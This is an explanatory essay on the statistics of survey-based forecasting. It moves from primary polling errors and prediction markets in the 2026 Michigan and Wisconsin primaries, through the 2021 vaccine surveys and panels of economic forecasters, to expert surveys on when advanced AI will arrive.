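The leader loses if the polls overstate the lead by more than the lead itself. If errors follow a normal curve centered on zero, the standard deviation is 1.25 times the average error, and the chance of winning is

Φ( lead / (1.25 × average error) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. For a Senate or governor primary, an average error of 13 points gives a standard deviation of about 16. A 10-point lead is then 0.61 standard deviations, and Φ(0.61) is 73%. With an average error of 5 points, more like that of a general election, the same lead wins 94% of the time. The middle column is close to the average error of a presidential primary.

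| Lead | Average error of 5 | Average error of 9 | Average error of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 60% | 57% |
| 5 | 79% | 67% | 62% |
| 10 | 94% | 81% | 73% |
| 15 | 99% | 91% | 82% |
| 20 | over 99% | 96% | 89% |
| 30 | over 99% | over 99% | 97% |

A 20-point lead in a governor primary is about as safe as an 8-point lead in a general election.

Morris calculates from data on Senate and governor primaries that a candidate with a 10-point lead wins 70% of the time, close to the formula's 73%. The difference could come from rounding or from the particular races in his data. But he puts misses of 20 points or more at about 10% of races, while a normal curve with an average error of 13 points implies about 22%.

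Morris's odds for Wisconsin do not fit either. He puts the chance of losing with a lead of 10 to 20 points at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 30. But if a 10-point lead wins 70% of the time, it loses 3 times in 10. By the formula, the chance of losing falls from about 1 in 4 with a 10-point lead to about 1 in 9 with a 20-point lead, which is the lead Hong lost. His odds would be right only if the average error were 6 to 9 points instead of 13. They do match the formula's odds for leads of 20 to 30 points, which are 1 in 9 and 1 in 30, so he may have attached them to the wrong range.

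The formula may also underestimate the chances of candidates with small leads. If leads are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points and the average error is 13 points, the leader should win about 62% of the time. In Morris's data, the leader won about 80% of such races. Luck may explain part of the gap, and undecided voters who follow the leader may explain another part. Errors in the leader's favor, such as the 27-point miss in Nevada in 2024, cannot make the leader lose.

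### Are the tails fatter than normal?

A distribution has fat tails if very large errors are more common than a normal curve with the same average error would predict. Morris says that the tails of primary polling error are fat, but his figures don't show it. He gives 20-point misses a 10% chance, less than half the normal curve's 22%. Fat tails wouldn't explain his 70% either, because a fat-tailed distribution with the same average error has more small errors as well as more very large ones, which makes a 10-point lead slightly safer.

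The table compares the normal curve with a common fat-tailed alternative, Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom. Both have an average error of 13 points.

| Lead | Chance of winning, normal | Chance of winning, fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 76% |
| 20 | 89% | 90% |
| 30 | 97% | 96% |
| 40 | 99.3% | 98.1% |

The 2020 presidential primaries offer a better test, because AAPOR's task force published both the mean error (10.0 points) and the median (8.0). With a mean of 10.0, the median would be about 8.5 for a normal curve and 7.4 for the *t* distribution, so the actual median was about midway between the two. The evidence is weak, because the 191 polls covered only 28 contests and polls of the same contest tend to miss together.

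The shape of the curve matters mainly for very large leads. At 40 points, the chance of an upset is 1 in 140 under the normal curve and 1 in 54 under the fat-tailed one. For leads of up to 30 points, the average error matters much more. Lowering it from 13 points to 9 raises a 10-point leader's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, while switching from the normal curve to the fat-tailed one raises it by 3.

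### Prediction markets in Michigan and Wisconsin

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 95 cents looks like a 95% probability. The two largest markets are Kalshi, which US regulators license, and Polymarket.

In mid-July, when one Michigan poll had El-Sayed well ahead and another had Haley Stevens well ahead, traders reasonably put El-Sayed's chances in the mid-60s (Defi Rate, *Prediction Markets Tighten On Michigan Democratic Senate Primary*, 2026). By primary day, his chances had risen to 98% on Kalshi and 99% on Polymarket (Evans, *El-Sayed Survives Michigan Primary, Prediction Markets Still Think He Wins In November*, 2026). He won by less than a point. A week later, Hong lost the Wisconsin primary after going in at 95% on Kalshi and 96% on Polymarket (Evans, *Prediction Markets Miss Again as Crowley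 Upsets Hong*, 2026).

| | Michigan | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Leader in the polls | El-Sayed by 14 | Hong by 20 |
| Market price on primary day | 98% to 99% | 95% to 96% |
| Chance from the formula, average error 13 | 80% | 89% |
| Average error that would justify the price | about 5 | 9 to 10 |
| Result | Won by 0.9 | Lost by 0.5 |

Wisconsin drew more criticism because the favorite lost, but the Michigan price was harder to defend. It made sense only if primary polls were as accurate as general-election polls. Professional forecasters have made the same mistake. Before Michigan's 2016 Democratic presidential primary, Hillary Clinton led one polling average by 21 points and FiveThirtyEight gave her a 99% chance of winning, according to Reason's *What's the Matter with Michigan* (2016). She lost to Bernie Sanders. Given the 9.3-point average error of presidential primary polls, a 21-point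 lead gives a candidate about a 96% chance of winning.

Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that Kalshi's founders replied to critics that a 5% chance is not zero. They are right, and one upset can't show that a 95% price was wrong. But there were other upsets in 2026. Traders gave Spencer Pratt a 75% chance of advancing from the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and he finished third. Thomas Massie had similar odds in a Kentucky House primary and lost. Journalists write about upsets and ignore the favorites who win, so a list like this can't show how often markets fail.

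Studies of all contracts avoid that problem, and they suggest the opposite. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Political prices were generally too close to 50%. A contract trading at 70 cents a week before the outcome had about an 83% chance of paying out. Le's correction for the last day would have raised Hong's 95% to almost 99%.

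Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found much the same on Polymarket. People who bought contracts at under 10 cents lost 19 cents on the dollar overall. The loss shrinks to 6 cents if each contract counts equally, and becomes a 4-cent gain if each event does, so the result depends heavily on a few events with many contracts or a lot of money. In politics, long shots lost money whether each contract or each dollar counted equally.

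Both studies group primaries with all other political contracts, including those on presidential elections, where polls are much more accurate. Prices could therefore be too cautious in politics as a whole but too confident in primaries. Nobody seems to have tested primaries separately, and a few dozen races would be too few to settle the question.

Forecasters should care more about whether prediction-market prices contain information that polls lack. They did in the Texas Democratic Senate primary in March 2026. Jasmine Crockett led the polling average for almost the whole campaign, but traders put her chances below 40% within a week of her entering the race in December, and James Talarico beat her by more than 6 points (Lovinger 2026, *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race*). On the same day, traders and most polls wrongly expected Ken Paxton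 to finish ahead of John Cornyn in the first round of the Republican primary.

In Michigan and Wisconsin, prices mostly seem to have followed the polls. Eddie Vale, a strategist who worked on Crowley's campaign, told Michigan Public that traders were "just reacting belatedly to public information". In Hawaii, Keohokalole's price on Kalshi jumped to 70% after his campaign released its internal poll. Traders may also rely on the price itself. Gelman (2016), in *Of polls and prediction markets*, argues that when people distrust the polls, they take the market price as the best available estimate and trade on it, which keeps the price stable without adding any information.

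Kalshi argues that its markets filter out misinformation because traders lose money when they act on it. The evidence from the fake polls is mixed. The fake Wisconsin poll moved neither market. After Bass shared the fake Los Angeles poll, her price on Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes, Peoples and colleagues report.

If market prices largely reflect polls, a forecaster who averages prices with polls counts the polls twice. Nate Silver thinks market prices don't belong in forecasting models at all. A price is still useful as a check, because a large gap between it and the forecast may mean traders know something the forecast misses.

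### Endorsements and other evidence

Other evidence deserves more weight in a primary than in a general election, because primary polls are less accurate. The usual way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by one over the square of its standard deviation. Suppose the polls have a candidate 20 points ahead, with a standard deviation of 16, and an estimate based on endorsements, money and the candidates' records has the race tied, with a standard deviation of 20. The polls get 61% of the weight, and the combined estimate is a 12-point lead with a standard deviation of 12.5. The leader's chance of winning falls from 89% on the polls alone to about 84%. If the polls had a standard deviation of 6, as in a general election, they would get 92% of the weight.

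The figure of 20 points is a guess, because nobody appears to have measured how well endorsements predict margins in state primaries. FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast succeeded, but endorsements were only one of its inputs, so its success doesn't show how well they predict margins on their own. In South Carolina in 2020 and in Michigan and Wisconsin in 2026, candidates who received late endorsements did better than the polls suggested, but people remember those cases partly because the candidates did well.

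In Wisconsin, there was plenty of evidence against a 20-point win for Hong. The governor had endorsed Crowley. Hong had no endorsement from Bernie Sanders or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the best-known democratic socialists in the country, and her opponents had outspent her 15 to 1. The mid-July Marquette Law School Poll found that 80% of Democratic primary voters thought it extremely or very important to nominate someone who could win in November. The same poll had Hong 3 points behind the Republican, Tom Tiffany, and Mandela Barnes 4 points ahead of him. A forecaster could have seen that voters had a reason to leave Hong, but could not have known how many would.

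A candidate's withdrawal is evidence too, but it may only reflect what the polls already show. When Barnes quit, he said it had become clear who the nominee would be, meaning Hong.

### A procedure for forecasting a primary

1. **Vet the polls.** In her interview with Desjardins and Anderson, the survey researcher Courtney Kennedy suggested asking whether the pollster is known and has a track record. Leave out any pollster who won't say where the sample came from or who did the interviews.
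2. **Check the dates.** Find the last withdrawal or major endorsement and give little weight to interviews that finished before it. If that leaves no polls, use the old ones and widen the range in step 6.
3. **Handle sponsored polls.** Leave them out if there are enough others. Otherwise use one per campaign and move its lead 5 to 7 points toward the opponent.
4. **Average the leads,** using only the latest poll from each pollster. Don't take comfort from how closely they agree.
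5. **Choose an average error from past races of the same type.** About 9 points suits a presidential primary and 13 a Senate or governor primary. Multiply by 1.25 to get the standard deviation, and don't reduce it because there are many polls.
6. **Widen it if unusually many voters are undecided.** Past errors already include a normal number of undecided voters, so only the excess counts. Suppose 15% is normal and the margin by which undecided voters favor the leader has a standard deviation of 40 points. With 34% undecided, as in Marquette's last poll, the extra error is √(13.6² − 6²), or 12 points. The standard deviation rises from 16 to about 20.
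7. **Add other evidence,** weighting it as above. Write down the estimate before looking at the polls, because it is easy to choose one that agrees with them.
8. **Convert the lead into a probability.** If more than two candidates could win, check each of them. In the last five polls before Barnes withdrew, Hong led him by 19 points and Crowley by 28, according to Washington Monthly. The formula gives Barnes a 12% chance of finishing ahead of her and Crowley 4%, so Hong's chance of losing to either was at most 16%. A simulation that draws an error for each candidate would give a more exact figure.
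9. **Compare the result with the market price.** Work out what average error would justify the price. If it is 5 points in a Senate primary, traders are probably overconfident.
10. **Link the errors when forecasting several races.** Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 between the polling errors for different offices in the same state and year. Nobody has a comparable figure for primaries in different states, and on the night that polls overstated Hong they understated Peggy Flanagan in Minnesota.
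11. **Publish the probability and keep score.** Over many races, candidates given an 80% chance should win about 80% of the time. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts.

On the morning of the Wisconsin primary, the FiftyPlusOne average had Hong 20 points ahead of Crowley, with about 20% undecided. Step 6 raises the standard deviation slightly, to 17 points, which gives Hong an 88% chance of winning based on the polls alone. Combining the polls with other evidence that pointed to a tie, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have lowered her chance to 81%. Crowley's chance would therefore have been between 12% and 19%, compared with 3.6% on Polymarket that morning.

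## Other surveys with thin or changing samples

Few people answer primary polls, the electorate changes from one primary to the next, and pollsters have no official figure to correct their samples against. Surveys on other subjects often have at least one of these problems. Researchers have closely studied surveys of Covid vaccination in the United States in 2021 and the panels of economists whom central banks ask about inflation and growth.

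### Vaccine surveys in 2021

In early 2021, several organizations were asking Americans whether they had had a Covid vaccine, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was adding up the doses that states reported. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) checks three online surveys of adults against the CDC's figures.

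| | Facebook survey | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook | Census Bureau | The polling firm Ipsos, for Axios |
| Answers | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| How it reached people | Invitations in the Facebook news feed | Texts and emails, to the 81% of households with contact details | A standing panel recruited by mail, with tablets and internet access for people who had none |
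| Weighted on education and race | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overstated uptake in mid-May by | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

The largest survey was the least accurate. Its margin of error was about a quarter of a point, even after allowing for weighting, and it missed by roughly 70 times that. The Axios–Ipsos ranges were much wider and contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Poor weighting explains only part of the Facebook survey's error. People with no more than a high school education were 39% of US adults but 21% of its weighted sample. In late March, the Household Pulse found that 39% of this group had received a first dose, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees. With those rates, the wrong education mix adds about 3 points to the Facebook survey's estimate, which was 11 points too high at the time. The Household Pulse weighted on education and race but still missed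 by 14 points in May. Within each group, vaccinated people must have been more willing to answer.

The way Ipsos recruited its panel seems to have mattered more than its weighting. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave on age and gender alone, roughly as the Facebook survey did, its error rose only from 1 point to 2. The same wave included 21 people without their own internet access, and dropping them raised the estimate by half a point.

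Small surveys can also be inaccurate, though. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the CDC figure. In India, the Facebook survey overstated vaccine uptake by an average of 37 points in mid-2021, and a survey about a tenth its size overstated it by 14, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*.

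### Meng's formula

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, one of Bradley's co-authors, had already worked out why a huge sample can be so wrong. In Meng (2018), *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the error of a survey average is

error = *c* × √( (1 − *f*) / *f* ) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of answers across the population, which measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question, σ is at most 0.5, when the population splits evenly. The correlation *c*, taken across the whole population, is between whether a person answered and what their answer is or would be, and it is zero if the two are unrelated.

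This is another form of the earlier formula for nonresponse bias, which divided a covariance by the average response rate. If answering is scored 1 and not answering 0, the average is *f* and the standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). The covariance is then *c* × σ × √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing it by *f* gives Meng's version. The formula is exact for any sample, however researchers collected it, as long as people answer truthfully.

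The United States had about 255 million adults, so 250,000 answers make *f* about 0.00098. Then (1 − *f*)/*f* is about 1,019, and its square root is 31.9. Roughly half of adults had had a first dose that spring, so σ was about 0.5. An error of 0.17 therefore requires

*c* = 0.17 / (31.9 × 0.5) = 0.011

This correlation means that vaccinated adults were about twice as likely as unvaccinated adults to answer in a given week (about 13 in every 10,000, compared with 6 or 7). Most researchers would ignore a correlation that small.

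A simple random sample of *n* people typically misses by σ/√*n*, so a miss of 0.17 implies an effective sample size of (0.5/0.17)², or about 9. Bradley and colleagues likewise put the Facebook survey's effective sample size at under 10 in April. By the same calculation, the effective sample size was about 13 for the Household Pulse, which had 75,000 answers, and about 140 for Axios–Ipsos, which had 1,000. These figures are rough because a single miss is partly luck.

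The calculation works for election polls too. Emerson interviewed 700 people for its last poll of Michigan's Democratic Senate primary and overstated Abdul El-Sayed's share of the two-candidate vote by 7.6 points, the typical error of a random sample of 43. Meng applied the calculation to the 2016 presidential election, using a large academic survey to estimate that the correlation between answering a survey and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

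Adding interviews is a very inefficient way to reduce this error. If *c* had stayed at 0.011, the Facebook survey would have needed nearly 8 million answers a week to cut its miss to 3 points, which a random sample of 280 people would have achieved. If vaccinated people had kept answering at twice the rate of everyone else, *c* would have risen with the size of the sample, and even 8 million answers would not have been enough. Meng compares random sampling to stirring soup, because one spoonful from a well-stirred pot is enough to judge the flavor, whatever the size of the pot.

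Researchers can't calculate *c* from the sample alone, because everyone in it answered. They need to learn the truth from another source, such as an election result. Meng suggests using the values from past elections to judge how wrong the next polls might be.

### What a biased survey can still measure

The Facebook survey's designers thought this judgment was too harsh. In *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), they explain that they built the survey to spot local outbreaks quickly, which takes many responses every day, not to give exact national totals.

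Their main objection is that *c* can rise while the survey stays the same. In their example, the population is split into two equal groups. People in the second group are half as likely to be vaccinated as people in the first and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. If 20% of the first group is vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey shows 18%. When the first group reaches 80%, the true rate is 60% and the survey shows 72%. The miss grows from 3 points to 12, although nobody has become more or less willing to answer.

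Suppose a survey always shows 1.2 times the true vaccination rate. It would reveal when vaccinations sped up or slowed down but exaggerate the pace by 20%. Bradley and colleagues, who complained that the two big surveys overstated the speed of the increase, and Reinhart and Tibshirani, who found that their own survey followed the trend closely in nearly every state, can therefore both be right.

The effective sample size of 9 applies only to the survey's estimate of the national rate. The survey was much better at ranking states. Even on March 27, when its ranking was close to its worst, matching that ranking would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people. By the summer, it would have taken 15,000 to 20,000.

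Primary polls can also get the direction of change right when they get the size of a lead wrong. State Navigate's Wisconsin polls greatly overstated Francesca Hong's lead, but the shift away from her among people it interviewed twice was in the right direction.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that Axios–Ipsos asked a different question. The two big surveys asked people whether they had had the vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one answer. People embarrassed to be unvaccinated could say that a relative had had it, so they had less reason to lie. Some of the small survey's advantage may therefore come from its wording, but neither side could settle this because nobody had tried both questions on the same people.

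### Panels of economic forecasters

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a panel of forecasters to predict US growth and inflation, and the European Central Bank does the same for the euro area. About 40 people answer the American survey and a little under 60 answer the European one, according to Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) in *Surveys of Professionals*. Some panel members leave, new ones join, and many skip rounds.

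News reports and economic models usually rely on the average forecast. In *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) warn that this average can change because different people answered. For example, if five people forecast inflation and the one with the highest forecast skips the second round, the average falls even if the other four keep their forecasts the same.

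| Forecaster | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 |
| E | 5.0 | No answer | Unknown |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 |

The average falls by 0.3 points, although everyone who answered twice raised their forecast. Engelberg and colleagues recommend following individual forecasters or a fixed group. Here the fixed group is forecasters A to D, whose average rises from 2.5 to 2.7. Recontact surveys of voters use the same idea.

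They also propose a way to keep E in the calculation, which *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?* (Clements, 2021) explains. The method assumes that the missing forecaster's change was between the smallest and largest observed changes. E's forecast then rose by 0.1 to 0.3, and the average for all five rose by 0.18 to 0.22. This range is far narrower than the worst-case bounds for polls because the assumption is much stronger. The assumption fails if E skipped the round because of a drastic change of view.

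Forecasters differ in lasting ways, so swapping an optimist for a pessimist moves a survey's average even when there is no economic news. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006) found that people who gave favorable estimates in one survey tended to do so again in later ones.

Permanent turnover has only a small effect. Clements counted an average of 39 respondents per round in the American survey from 1991 to 2014, with 1.4 joining and 1.4 leaving. If the newcomers forecast inflation a full point higher than the people they replaced, the average would rise by less than 0.04 points. Skipped rounds probably matter more. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) report in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* that more than 130 forecasters have taken part in the European survey,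 over half of them irregularly. If 10 of 58 respondents were replaced by others who forecast inflation half a point higher, the average would rise by almost 0.1 points.

Johnson and colleagues tried to correct for absent forecasters with a model that estimates each one's forecast from what the others report and how the forecasts usually move together. It predicted inflation better than a simple average of whoever had answered, especially in volatile periods. But they tested it mainly on the 16 forecasters with the fullest records, and a panel of mostly occasional members would give such a model less data.

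Polling averages have the same weakness. If the two mid-July Michigan polls that differed by 20 points had come out a week apart, a simple average of each week's polls would have swung by 20 points even if no voter had changed their mind. Comparing each pollster's new poll with their previous one avoids this.

### Five questions for any survey-based forecast

1. **Is the population defined?** The Census Bureau can count US adults, but nobody can list next month's primary voters. Forecaster panels are vaguer still. Engelberg and colleagues argue that users could ignore changes in a panel if its organizers had recruited at random from a stable population and if taking part had nothing to do with people's beliefs. They know of no evidence for either condition. Without a defined population, *f* in Meng's formula has no meaning, and a margin of error has none either.

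2. **Have people formed a view?** People know whether they have had an injection, while many primary voters don't yet know whom they will choose. Most forecasters in the American survey use a model and adjust its results, so they usually have a view on inflation before anyone asks. Members of the public may not, and then the wording can shape the answer. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, describes tests by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York of a question about "prices in general". People who thought of their own shopping expected larger increases than people who thought of inflation. One check is to ask, give people a relevant fact and ask again. If the answers jump, the first ones were probably not settled views.

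3. **Who replies?** Vaccinated people answered the Facebook survey more readily, and Hong's supporters may have done the same with polls. In the European panel, the forecasters who take part most often also tend to make smaller errors, Johnson and colleagues found. Clements cites evidence that fewer forecasters answer when the outlook is uncertain, which is when central banks most need them. Anyone who repeats a survey should publish the change among people who answered both times alongside the change in the average.

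4. **Is there an outside figure to weight to?** From June 2021, the AP-NORC poll weighted its Covid surveys to the CDC's count, which made its estimate of uptake correct by design. As with weighting an election poll by past vote, the unvaccinated people who answer may still differ from the ones who don't. Primary pollsters have no comparable figure for ideology, and nobody has one for what economists as a whole believe.

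5. **Is there a record of past misses?** The American forecaster survey has run since 1968, so its users can check more than 200 rounds against what happened. But a record can mislead if conditions change. In Germany, 34 vaccine surveys missed by a median of 9.8 points among adults under 60, according to *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*. Of the eight earliest, seven gave figures that were too low, whereas most of the later ones were too high. Anyone who had used the early record to adjust the later surveys upward would usually have made them worse.

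### Deciders and predictors

Voters decide the outcome that pollsters ask them about. If a pollster interviewed everyone who voted, on the day they voted, and they all told the truth, the poll would match the result. The vaccine surveys were similar because people were reporting on themselves. But economists only predict inflation, so even if a central bank interviewed every economist in the world about next year's rate, they could all be wrong.

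The error of a forecaster survey has two parts:

error = (survey average − average of all forecasters) + (average of all forecasters − outcome)

Meng's formula, response rates and changes in the panel all concern the first part. In an election poll, the second part is the difference between what voters intend when interviewed and what they do, and it shrinks as the vote approaches. In a survey of economic forecasters, the second part depends on how well the profession understands the economy, and better sampling does not reduce it.

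Forecasters tend to make the same mistakes, as Johnson and colleagues found in the European survey. If each forecaster has a typical error of 1 point and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the average of 40 forecasters has a typical error of 0.72 points, and the average of the entire profession 0.71. Recessions are the best-known example. Economists have usually failed to predict them, and their recession forecasts have not improved despite changes in their methods, according to Sinclair (2020) in *Continuities and Discontinuities in Economic Forecasting*.

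A narrow margin of error on a survey of forecasters therefore means only that the survey measured their opinion precisely. Agreement among forecasters doesn't make the outcome more certain, just as agreement among polls didn't in Wisconsin.

The difference also changes what makes a good sample. Every vote counts the same, so a pollster wants a sample that looks like the electorate. A forecaster survey doesn't have to look like the profession if some members predict better than others. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (Rich and Tracy, 2021) found such systematic differences in the European panel. Giving better forecasters more weight is hard, however, and Johnson and colleagues note that a simple average is often difficult to beat. It takes a long record to separate skill from luck. For inflation, that record grows every quarter, but for a single event that may be decades away, such as the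 arrival of advanced AI, there are no past outcomes to judge forecasters by.

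## Surveys of AI researchers on when advanced AI will arrive

In 1972 Donald Michie asked people at a lecture series at University College London when machines would reach something like human intelligence. Most expected it to take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), and they were right. Researchers have since run many similar surveys, which now ask for dates and probabilities. All five questions about survey-based forecasts apply to these surveys.

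### The main surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known series of these surveys. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions each time, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the first round, the team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). For the 2022 round, the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published at the same conferences in 2021, and 738 replied.

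Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five conferences and one journal, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. In a pilot, they offered some people $50 and others nothing. Those offered $50 replied at a much higher rate, so the team offered it to everyone, and 2,778 people replied.

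The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents consider only whether such machines are possible, not whether anyone uses them. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her team fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, then average the curves. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047. News reports usually quote only the 50% year.

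In late 2019, a different team surveyed machine-learning researchers, who gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Müller and Bostrom surveyed people in 2012 and 2013 and found a median estimate of about 2040 to 2050 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions to a standing group of experts, along with superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters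 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

| Survey | People asked | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Several groups of AI researchers | 170 | – | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
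| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at the same two | 738 | over 11% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Standing panel | – | – | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The last row isn't comparable with the others because its estimates assume that AGI arrives this century, leaving out the 20% chance that it doesn't. With that chance included, a 50% overall probability corresponds to 62.5% on the panel's estimates, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so interpolating puts the overall 50% year at about 2057. AGI is also an easier target than high-level machine intelligence because it excludes physical work.

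### Who counts as an expert

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. The conference attendees were the most likely to reply, and they also gave the earliest dates for advanced AI.

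AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who published at certain venues, instead of choosing individuals. Anyone can therefore count the population it surveys, which isn't true of surveys of economic forecasters. But that population includes students who helped with one paper on image compression and leaves out senior engineers at AI companies who no longer publish.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth in AI than people at the companies building the most advanced systems. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the difference, but a survey's median will depend on its mix of the two groups, perhaps heavily. By the wrong-electorate formula, if company researchers expected advanced AI 15 years earlier than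 academics did, adding 20 points to their share of the sample would move the average date by 3 years. Nobody can say what the right mix is, because there is no agreed list of experts.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first full report on LEAP, counts computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts. Economists probably know more than engineers about how quickly companies adopt new technology, but less about what the next model will be able to do.

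### How far the wording moves the answer

Grace and colleagues asked another 774 respondents in 2023 about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Their answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap was over 60 years in all three survey rounds from 2016 to 2023.

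The team doesn't know why, but the questions differ in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem far away. Some people may also have estimated when companies would replace everyone, rather than when they could, although the instructions told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

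One wording of the question produced twice the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence as the other. Half of the respondents gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half gave the number of years until the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The first wording put the 50% date 34 years away, in 2057, and the second put it 17 years away, in 2040. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the survey team gave them equal weight, which produced the headline figure of 2047.

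Respondents were randomly assigned to one of the two wordings, so the gap is strong evidence that the wording affected their answers. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind, much as many voters have not settled on a candidate months before a primary.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves also require judgment. Suppose three researchers put the chance of an event by 2040 at 60%, 55% and 5%. The median is 55%, which makes the event more likely than not by then, but the average is only 40%. AI Impacts uses averages and the Forecasting Research Institute usually reports medians, so part of any difference between their dates comes from how they combine the answers.

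In an early wave of LEAP, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked members what share of the panel would say that each description matched reality. It then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that these are different quantities. If everyone expects 23% of the experts to choose "rapid" in 2030, the average answer is 23% even if everyone is certain that most of the panel will choose something else. The institute corrected the report's wording after the criticism.

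The 2026 question about AGI is similar, since members predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This gives the forecast a clear test, but people who think their colleagues will be slow to admit that AGI exists will give a later date. The institute's article also defines AGI inconsistently, using a 90th-percentile professional as the standard in the main text and top human performance in a footnote.

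### New evidence or new respondents

In 2016, AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date barely moved in the 2022 survey, to 2060, but fell to 2047 fourteen months later. Over the same fourteen months, the 50% date for full automation of labor fell from 2164 to 2116. New evidence is the obvious explanation, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. But AI Impacts also expanded from two venues to six, and each round mostly reaches different people, so changes in the sample may have contributed.

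The change in respondents probably explains little of the drop. Grace and colleagues found that people who had published at the original two conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else. The largest difference they report between groups is 11 years, with people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expecting the event sooner than people who studied elsewhere. If the Asian-educated share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points, the average date would have moved by about 2 years. The mix of wordings doesn't explain the drop either, because even the wording that produces later dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 than both wordings combined gave in 2022.

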